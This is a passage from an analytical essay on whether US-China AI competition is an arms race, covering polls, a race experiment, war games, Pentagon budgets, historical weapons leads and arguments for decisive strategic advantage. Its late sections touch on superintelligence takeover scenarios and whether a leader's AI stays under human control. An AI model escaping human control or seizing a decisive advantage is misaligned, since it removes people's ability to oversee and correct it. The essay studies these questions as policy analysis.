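The two statements also concern different races. The investment is military, but the examples of cooperation are joint work between American and Chinese research labs and common safety standards. A country could buy more military drones and still agree with China on how to test chatbots. Many respondents apparently saw no conflict between the two policies, as their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The correlation was −0.12 among readers of the Musk article, which is still weak but suggests that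 the warning led some of them to treat the policies as alternatives.

Another question in the survey is worded as if fast progress were careless progress. Zhang and Dafoe asked how important it was to prevent a US-China arms race from escalating, and the average answer was 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their description included the worry that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they don't fully understand, so the answers don't distinguish people who feared only untested weapons from those who feared only a build-up of reliable ones.

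### Polls on China and safety rules

Recent polls find support among Americans both for leading in AI and for safety rules. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of those surveyed from 22 to 28 June called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from earlier that month. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

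Many people who want the United States to lead in AI also want to keep rules on its safety. In a Gallup poll, 79 per cent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In addition, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of both Republicans and independents supported keeping rules on AI safety and data security. Since at least 79 per cent of adults held each view, at least 58 per cent must hold both.

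Some polls ask people to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran from 3 to 7 April. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as potentially giving up the American lead to China. In an earlier poll reported by TIME, a large majority of voters were also sceptical of racing China without rules at home. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reports another such poll, though its sponsor was a campaign of actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

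A forced choice shows what people would give up if the trade-off were real, but not whether it is real. Respondents who think safety rules would barely delay American companies can't say so. If they pick the rules, the pollster counts them as willing to fall behind China, though they don't expect that to happen. These polls may therefore overstate how much people would sacrifice for safety, even if they correctly show that most people want it.

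The word "lead" causes a further problem because, like "dominance" in the AI Action Plan, it can mean a commercial or a military advantage. The questions below are invented, and each begins, "Should the law make companies test powerful AI models before release, even if..."

| Ending of the question | What a respondent has to take for granted |
|---|---|
| "...American companies lose customers to Chinese ones?" | Testing delays products long enough for buyers to switch |
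| "...China's army gets better weapons first?" | Delaying commercial models also holds back the American army |
| "...America loses its lead in AI to China?" | Testing costs America a lead, but of an unspecified kind |

A person could reasonably answer yes to the question about customers and no to the one about weapons. The last ending will lead some respondents to imagine lost sales and others a lost war, and the pollster could not tell from the percentages how many imagined each. A politician could then cite people's fear of a Chinese army as evidence that they want to protect American software companies.

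The difference between these contests also shows up in behaviour. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public cares strongly about keeping an edge over China. Yet after its release in January 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores. The people downloading it may not have been the ones who worry about China, but even someone who does can reasonably want a free chatbot, since choosing a product doesn't mean taking a side in an arms race.

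According to the AI Policy Institute, voters support binding standards across different framings of the question. This is good evidence that their support doesn't depend on one particular wording. Varying the premise would be even more informative, for example by telling some respondents that testing takes three days and others that it takes a year.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a simulated race, whereas polls record what people say about a race they are not in. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 finished. Each volunteer played a company racing one other company, and in every round both companies chose between safe and unsafe development.

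A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

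These rules strongly encourage racing. The table works out one player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum is 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the game is a race to the bottom only at 60 or 90 per cent. At every level, a player who makes just one unsafe choice takes the whole prize from a rival who makes none.

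Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, but these failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, which was somewhat less careful than the other two, although one figure caption has the direction reversed.

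When they explored the data afterwards, the researchers found that people were more likely to act unsafely if their opponent had just done so. In the main analysis, someone who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of acting unsafely would have a chance of about 65 or 70 per cent after an opponent's unsafe choice. The kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered gives a smaller increase, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

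The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both sides had just played safe, players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. For players who had just acted unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, not proof of cause. The idea is still plausible because people in earlier contest experiments they cite took more risks when they had little chance of winning, and because it fits the models in which those who are behind gamble.

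Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. That would require some participants to play alone, with a prize for covering a set distance. The setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, so the results reveal little about how willing people are to endanger others to win.

### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually eight to twelve people formed four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. In each turn, which represented two years, a team devised up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among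 AI projects. It could keep either decision secret. The most advanced projects led to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed such a system, a dice roll usually decided whether it was safe.

The games contained several kinds of race. Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. In most games, governments also competed through companies, by funding them or buying their services. In a large minority, the two states competed directly, often after nationalising a company. A commercial race could therefore become a race between states, but only after a government decided to make it one.

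Being ahead did not make a team secure. In quite a few games, the team that was behind launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down were rare and often broke down, because at least one team usually chose to cheat when the facilitator secretly asked each whether it would comply.

Companies spent much effort persuading governments that safety mattered, then often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Some players paused development earlier, which often led to a better ending.

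Much of this racing follows from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, and they let governments win by accumulating military, cyber or diplomatic power. They also call the game "implicitly zero sum". The game is therefore weak evidence about whether real companies would race and real governments would struggle to keep up.

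The refusals to delay are harder to attribute to the rules, which allowed delay. The players knew about the danger, and at least 39 of the 43 groups included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But a team that delayed might lose the game, while a team that caused a catastrophe only heard an unhappy ending. The players were also acting as they imagined a technology company would, so their choices show what informed people expect of such companies. Their portrayal of the Chinese government as at least as careful as the American one likewise reflects their expectations. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, or online.

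The evidence also depends heavily on the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided how the players' improvised actions turned out and then co-wrote the study. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and an independent interviewer could not have removed them.

The designers may be able to run a better test. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", a set of options for governing advanced AI that teams could develop much as they developed the technology. The study leaves out the games that used it. If teams with those options raced less than earlier teams, that would help show how much of the racing came from the players and how much from the choices the rules had offered them.

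## Commercial and military AI in budgets, plans and contracts

If the rivalry between AI companies is an arms race between their countries, military budgets should reflect it. The US government, at least, publishes enough about its spending to check this.

### Scharre's spending test

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, ran this check in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, in which an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The pressure to spend must come from the rivalry rather than domestic politics, and the rivals must be roughly comparable in strength. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per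 cent, with rates as high as 25 per cent possible.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and strength, but he thought their AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. In his interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent, based on a Bloomberg estimate that was a couple of years old. He said AI was "not even a priority" for defence leaders, whatever they claimed, and that their actual priority was a fighter jet.

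These figures are budget shares rather than growth rates, so they don't directly test for an arms race as Wallace defines it, but they do show that AI could hardly have been driving one. If AI is 1 per cent of military spending, it has to grow elevenfold in a year to raise the total by 10 per cent on its own.

### What the Pentagon has asked for since

For 2027, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link its sensors, commanders and weapons, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). That is 4 per cent of its total request of $1,450 billion, or four times Scharre's figure.

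However, $46 billion of the AI money belongs to a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The table gives the shares with and without that package. Its lower rows add drones and other uncrewed systems, which the Pentagon lists separately.

| | Amount | Share of the whole request |
|---|---|---|
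| AI and command networks, with the package | $58.5 billion of $1,450 billion | 4.0% |
| AI and command networks, without it | $12.5 billion of $1,100 billion | 1.1% |
| The same plus uncrewed systems, with the package | $112.5 billion of $1,450 billion | 7.8% |
| The same plus uncrewed systems, without it | $27.3 billion of $1,100 billion | 2.5% |

The lower rows overstate spending on AI, since many of these machines are remotely operated. Scharre says people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine. But any public count may miss secret programmes. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and gives no details because they are classified.

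Congress seems unlikely to approve the whole package. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying in November that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a Senate plan to move about a fifth of the package into the ordinary budget, with missile defence, drones and munitions among the priorities. Hegseth is still pressing for the full amount, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. For now, Scharre's 1 per cent is a fair estimate of AI's share of the ordinary request, though the administration would like it to be 4 per cent.

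The sharpest increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops autonomous weapons. It received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon wants to give it $54.6 billion in 2027, according to DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg. Most of that money also depends on reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The House Appropriations Committee instead approved $1 billion for the group, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. Even that would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget, though almost any serious programme grows very quickly when it starts with so little money.

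American military spending as a whole is now growing at the rate Wallace associated with arms races. It rose by 17 per cent in 2026, before adjusting for inflation, and the request would raise it by another 44 per cent, or about 9 per cent without the reconciliation package. This growth is stronger evidence of an arms race than anything in the AI budget, but most of the new money is not for AI. The package includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, $47 billion for munitions and $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other buildings. The $46 billion for AI is about a tenth of the total increase.

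The reasons for the increase are mixed too. The Pentagon names deterring China as one of its aims, but Rogers wants any smaller bill to fill "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created", and replacing weapons after a campaign is different from answering a rival's build-up. Wallace's definition also requires a second state whose spending is growing abnormally, so an American budget can provide only half of the evidence. If the United States is in an arms race, its budget suggests that the race is mainly in missiles, aircraft and ships.

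### Private money and cheap weapons

Companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that the largest American data-centre companies invested over $300 billion in data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025. That is more than five times the Pentagon's full AI request for 2027, and 24 times the part that doesn't depend on reconciliation. Lewis concludes in his CEPA article that creating AI tools is "largely a business competition" among dozens of private actors, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of success. He adds that the American private sector invests almost three times as much as China's.

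Scharre argued in 2021 that counting private investment would weaken the case for an arms race, since most of it doesn't go into weapons. This is right about what companies are trying to build, but an army can buy the result without having paid to develop it. The 2027 request sets aside $2.2 billion for research on AI methods and $6.8 billion for fitting AI into military systems, including AI that anyone can buy. With a small line in a military budget, the armed forces can therefore use technology that cost investors hundreds of billions.

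Spending is also a poor measure of military effect when weapons are cheap. In Scharre's own example, Ukraine sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with small drone boats that cost a few tens of millions in all. Software can be even cheaper, since each extra copy costs almost nothing. The spending test is good evidence that AI has not caused an arms race as scholars define one, but it is a poor guide to how much AI could change a war.

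Scharre thinks that military AI is dangerous even without an arms race. He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, and his main worry is speed. If one army lets machines make decisions because they are faster, its rivals may have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes, and regulators responded by making trading halt automatically when prices move too fast. Two armies at war have no such regulator, so a clash between their machines could escalate before either government understood it.

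He also fears that armies will deploy systems before testing them properly, but his example involves no foreign rival. In April 2000, a V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed and killed 19 American service members. The programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic effect that caused the crash. Government investigators blamed schedule pressure, and the programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over testing. Armed forces can evidently skip tests for bureaucratic reasons, so persuading officials that there is no AI arms race would not be enough to make their weapons safe.

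### What China says it wants

The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, launched in 2025, is mainly a programme for putting AI to use in industry, science and public services. It sets targets for adoption but no date for reaching AGI. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast episode, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the competition a race because the American and Chinese goals are so different. Bego separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. She expects China to be better placed in the last two.

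If Chan is right, Americans who want to beat China to AGI may be racing a country that is mostly pursuing other goals. That weakens the argument for hurrying to AGI, though China's goals could change, and companies such as DeepSeek may have ambitions beyond the government's plans. China's current goals are much weaker evidence about weapons, because a government that wants AI mainly for factories can still put it in drones.

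China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and universities are supposed to share technology with the armed forces. This is the most direct reason for treating Chinese commercial success as a military matter, because a firm that improves image recognition for factory robots may also be improving it for missiles. But the policy doesn't guarantee that the armed forces will use the technology well. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre estimates that the American armed forces are at least five years behind the best available AI, perhaps ten, so a lead of six to twelve months between companies "means nothing" on the battlefield. The important question is which army will learn to use AI better, and he doesn't think the answer is clear.

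American companies are also moving closer to the US military. Bego calls the trend "patriotic tech" and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft are all seeking defence contracts. These ties are looser than a state policy of fusion, since an American company can refuse a contract, and Anthropic has had a public dispute with the Pentagon. But a Chinese official who reasoned as Americans do about military-civil fusion would conclude that American commercial AI is military too.

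### A general-purpose technology

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it can improve most parts of an economy, as electricity and telecommunications did. The Bennett School essay puts AI in this group and concludes that the arms-race metaphor misleads governments, especially those of middle-sized countries, into thinking they must choose a side. It argues that their security depends more on finding a place in supply chains that no country controls alone. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components. The benefits of general-purpose technologies also tend to come late and from unexpected uses. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and the essay suggests that its decisive application was the washing machine.

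Scharre agrees that AI resembles electricity, but he uses the history of the industrial revolution to show how such a technology can matter to armies. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 per cent in Russia. In 1790, Europe, China and India each made roughly a quarter to a third of the world's manufactured goods. By 1900 Europe made 62 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

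This is stronger support for OpenAI's argument than the marine chronometer, and a frightening precedent for any country that expects to fall behind. But it took most of a century, and early users of industrial technology gained much more than early inventors who failed to spread it. It supports getting AI into hospitals, factories and offices, but gives no reason to think that launching a model three months before a competitor will decide a war.

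### The case that the rivalry is strategic

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the opposite case for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, that China is planning an invasion of Taiwan, and that each side can use AI to get what it wants. On this view it hardly matters whether AI is a weapon, because rivalry between states gives military significance to whatever makes them powerful. They also hold that no agreement about the technology can remove the political quarrel behind the rivalry.

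They also expect any AI treaty to work against the United States, because American courts would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own developers cheat. Inspectors could not easily catch the cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any visible change. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China what it needs to build AI, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them.

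Their political argument doesn't depend on calling AI an arms race. Like Scharre and the Bennett School, they call AI a general-purpose capability, and they criticise both governments for treating it as a class of weapons that a treaty could limit by number. They could be right about China's aims even if the Pentagon budgeted less for AI, because military spending on AI isn't enough to establish what the Chinese leadership intends to do with its power.

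Their treatment of DeepSeek is less convincing. They describe China as using American models to train its own and then releasing its models "in such a way as to damage the economics" of American companies. Giving away a product to undercut an expensive rival is a familiar tactic in a market race. It is evidence of a Chinese state strategy only if the state directed the release or gained power from it, and they show neither. They say the section containing this claim was largely the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with their editing.

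Their two proposals about chips are also somewhat at odds. They say that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but the export controls they favour require governments to know where chips go. Sales controls are easier to operate than a treaty because the seller is subject to American or allied law. Still, they cite smugglers who allegedly hid where servers were going and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If governments learn to trace chips well enough to stop this, the same methods could help verify an agreement.

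### Models, chips and cyber attacks

Commercial AI already reaches armed forces in several ways, most simply through sales. Bego describes how armies adapt commercial language models for analysing intelligence, directing forces and choosing targets, and run military systems on ordinary cloud services. The supplier gains another customer in a market race, and the buyer may be taking part in an arms race. The contract connects the two races, but it doesn't turn all of the supplier's other products into military ones.

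Commercial and military AI also use the same type of chip. The $46 billion in the reconciliation package would pay mainly for government-owned AI infrastructure, from large computing centres to containers of equipment that troops can move. DefenseScoop quotes the officials' plan for an "initial fleet of state-of-the-art GPUs", which commercial developers also compete to buy. A company that sells an advanced chip may not know whether it will be used to train a shopping assistant or to support an army.

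Cyber capability links commercial and military AI most closely, because a commercial model can acquire it without anyone building a weapon. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. A software company would pay for such a model to find and fix flaws in its products, and an intelligence agency could use the same flaws to break into them.

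Dodge and Hochberg infer that a single firm can now produce offensive cyber capability on a larger scale than states can. This goes beyond the result, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and intelligence agencies don't publish what they can do. But the result shows that a company competing for customers can produce something armies would want.

Armies don't have to wait years to benefit from commercial AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for an espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government bodies. The tool carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only about four of the intrusions succeeded. Scharre argues that military adoption is too slow for a short commercial lead to matter. That argument is strong for tanks and aircraft but weak in this case, because the attackers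 could use a commercial product almost as soon as its maker released it.

### Which parts are military

The term "AI race" covers activities with very different connections to war, so a single policy for all of them is bound to be wrong for some.

| Part of the competition | Connection to war | Export controls | Domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, targeting and command software | Military from the start | License them like other arms | Testing standards for the armed forces and their suppliers |
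| Advanced chips | Commercial, with military side effects | A reasonable case if they delay military uses for long enough | Duties on sellers and cloud companies to know their customers |
| The most capable general-purpose models | Commercial, with military side effects, above all in cyber operations | Limits on who can obtain or use the most dangerous versions | Tests for dangerous abilities and protection against theft |
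| AI in shops, offices, hospitals and factories | Little, except through long-run economic growth | Little reason for any | Ordinary consumer, safety and competition law |

The case for controlling chips depends on facts about chips and armies, not on what people call the competition. Lewis doubts that the controls can work, because a country can combine many weaker chips or write more efficient software. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in these technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could achieve the longer figure. The controls mainly reduce American companies' sales if Lewis is right, but could hold back Chinese military computing for years if Dodge and Hochberg are right. That delay would have some value even to people who think AGI is a distraction.

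Chip controls do little to stop an attacker who rents an American model over the internet, as the group using Claude Code did. Stopping that group depends on domestic rules, such as requiring developers to check their customers, watch for misuse and give defenders time to repair flaws before a general release. In this part of the competition with China, such rules are a form of national defence. A company might object that they slow it down, but exempting it would help the foreign attackers it cites as its reason for needing an exemption.

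Requiring tests of other commercial models has little effect on the armed forces' weapons. If the armed forces take five years to put a new model into use, a test that delays its commercial release by three months adds at most 5 per cent to their wait. The test adds no delay if the government lets military engineers work on the model in the meantime.

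## Whether being first has made anyone secure

Even if an AI system matters to an army, building it first makes a country safer only if the lead lasts long enough to be useful and doesn't provoke something worse. Past cases of governments being first with powerful new weapons provide some evidence.

### Battleships and bombs

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns and new turbine engines. It could outrun and outshoot every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. This made older battleships less valuable, and Britain had far more of those than anyone else. Germany had little hope of matching the older fleet, but it could hope to catch up in the new type, of which Britain had only one. Germany's first ships of this type entered service in October 1909, less than three years later. Britain still had more of them than Germany when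 war broke out in 1914, but only because it had kept building them at great expense.

But coming second might have been worse. The United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so Britain's old fleet would soon have lost much of its value anyway. Building the Dreadnought may have been a sensible move in an arms race, but Britain still had to keep competing.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites this four-year monopoly as evidence against the belief that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead for good. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. It may have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe,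 though nobody knows whether Stalin wanted one.

The United States also overestimated its lead. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Spies in the American programme had given Soviet scientists a design to copy. But the most valuable secret was that such a bomb worked, and the bombing of Japan had shown that to every physicist in the world.

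Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) concludes that victories in the nuclear and space races haven't "lasted long or meant much". That is too sweeping for the bomb, which mattered a great deal in the war against Japan, which had no bomb and no time to build one. A short lead can decide a war that is already under way, but it is much less useful in a long peacetime rivalry, unless the country ahead is willing to start a war before its lead runs out.

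### Leads that lasted

Some leads have lasted for decades. The American air force began flying the F-117, an aircraft shaped to be almost invisible to radar, in 1983. China's first stealth fighter entered service 34 years later, in 2017. The American designers relied on equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in 1962, so secret theory explains little of the delay. Turning those equations into a working aircraft took special materials, very precise manufacturing and a lot of money.

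Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, is a commercial example. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first such machine in 2010 and has been the only company selling them since. A competitor can buy the published research, but it also needs mirrors, lasers and control systems that a few suppliers spent decades learning to make. ASML's lead let the Dutch government, and the American government that lobbied it, deny these machines to China, but it did not make the Netherlands a great military power.

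Arbel and Tokson treat stealth and lithography as the best counterexamples to their claim that knowledge leaks. They attribute these exceptions to industrial capacity, capital and tacit manufacturing knowledge (skills that engineers learn by practice and can't fully write down). Germany caught up with the Dreadnought quickly because it already had shipyards, gun foundries and naval architects, and anyone could see what the new ship was.

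The bomb fits this explanation less well, because the Soviet Union built one in four years even though it required enormous factories. Stalin's determination to have it probably made the difference. The Soviet Union could manage without stealth aircraft because it had other defenses, such as anti-aircraft missiles. If this is right, long leads are most likely in technologies that a rival can do without, because a rival has the strongest reason to catch up when a lead threatens its survival.

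Even a long lead protects its holder only against some enemies. The F-117 stealth bomber flew over Baghdad in 1991 without loss, but in 1999 Serbian troops shot one down with a missile system the Soviet Union designed around 1960. Neither stealth nor anything else freed the United States from worrying about Russian nuclear missiles.

### How AI techniques spread

Leads in AI methods have been much shorter. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a design that lets a model relate every word in a passage to every other. It underlies nearly all of today's chatbots. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Because Google had published the design, this is weak evidence about how fast a secret would spread, but it shows that a technique's inventor may not be the one who profits from it.

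The case of o1 is more informative because OpenAI kept its methods secret. Released in September 2024, o1 was the company's first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computing at this stage would help. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed that the approach worked on a large scale, and that competitors then redirected their efforts towards it. As with the bomb, the most useful fact was that it could be done, and the release made that public. In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that also performed well.

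Rivals have several other ways to learn from a leader. Some companies release their models openly. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Another method is distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies copied its models this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for a busy programmer. Arbel and Tokson add that a company's networked data centre would be easier for spies to enter than a secret weapons laboratory.

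They conclude from this that speeding up can speed up rivals too. "The faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will develop comparable systems", they write, and the reverse also holds. Suppose a follower always copies the leader after six months. If the leader reaches some level of capability a year earlier than planned, so does the follower. The lead is still six months, and both countries have lost a year to prepare.

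Arbel and Tokson also make the stronger claim that a leader's speed can narrow the gap. They think the American lead before o1 depended on chips, data and money, and that o1 shifted the competition towards clever methods, where Chinese laboratories could compete. This may have happened, but the evidence is weak. R1 came only four months after o1, so DeepSeek was quite possibly working on reasoning already, in which case o1 confirmed its existing plans. Reasoning models also need a lot of computing power to produce each answer, so chips still matter. And OpenAI had announced a successor to o1 before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek had matched a model that was no longer OpenAI's best.

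### Where the best model matters

The Harvard economist Jason Furman also thinks that rivals will copy each other, and that a country can protect only "a small edge". In a September 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Who'll win AI race?*, he compares the best AI models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour. A racing driver needs one, but most people would do just as well with a much slower car. He thinks the economic benefit will depend much more on how people use AI in their jobs than on which country had the best model first.

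Furman makes an exception for cyber security and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". In these contests a capability is useful only to the extent that it exceeds the rival's. He therefore thinks people who refuse to slow down because of China are partly right, though he also suspects them of some convenient rationalisation.

Graylin doubts that even a cyber lead lasts. He points to benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT 5.5, which anyone could use, did as well in cyber security as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Those results show how briefly one American company led another, but we can infer little about China from them. The comparison also leaves out the lasting benefits a short lead can have for a defender. If a bank uses a two-month lead to find and repair a flaw in its software, the flaw stays repaired after the lead has gone. So whether a cyber lead brings security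 depends heavily on whether its holder uses it to make repairs.

For most other military purposes, Scharre's point about slow adoption applies. Graylin says the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work. He cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If a country's laboratories are six months ahead of its rival's but it takes a year longer to put a model into service, its forces are using models six months behind its rival's. A commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations asks what the first country to reach AGI could do in a six-month lead that would put it in a categorically different position from the second. People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage have an answer.

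### The case for lasting dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic answer in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares the leader's head start over the next project with the time it takes AI to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If that transition takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes days or weeks, a leader only a few months ahead will finish before anyone else has begun, and could then use its superintelligence to stop the others.

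In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one or less. Katzke and Futerman quote him in *The Manhattan Trap* as predicting a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He therefore urges the American government to build such systems first, and adds that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work.

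The shortness of past leads in AI is less reassuring if progress is about to speed up a great deal. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. At ten times the usual speed, the four months between o1 and R1 would equal about three years of ordinary progress, roughly the lead that the Dreadnought gave Britain. At a hundred times, they would equal 33 years, about as long as the American lead in stealth.

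Technology gaps of that size have sometimes led to conquest, as when industrial Europe took over much of the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Smallpox and thousands of local allies also contributed to the Spanish victory, but steel and horses certainly helped.

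Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a milder version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", to stay ahead by controlling the supply of chips and building quickly. The coalition would use AI for "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the American dominance that followed the Cold War and lasted perhaps two decades.

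These proposals depend on different premises. Bostrom's argument requires the transition to be shorter than the leader's lead. Aschenbrenner's also requires the United States to turn its better AI into working weapons and overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, both before those rivals interfere. Amodei's does not require defeating nuclear deterrence, since Russia still had thousands of warheads in 1991, but it does require his coalition to hold together and keep control of chips. All three require the winner to control its own AI.

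The argument for a decisive strategic advantage has at least five steps. The lead must grow, become military power, defeat nuclear deterrence, survive rivals' attempts to stop it, and stay under human control. Someone who thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all five at about 33 per cent. That is high enough to take seriously, but far below the certainty with which people often say the winner will take everything.

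### Can self-improvement outrun imitation?

The lead is most likely to grow through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. How much the leader gains depends on whether each generation takes less time to build than the last. If every generation takes 12 months and the follower keeps to the same schedule six months behind, the leader is never more than one generation ahead.

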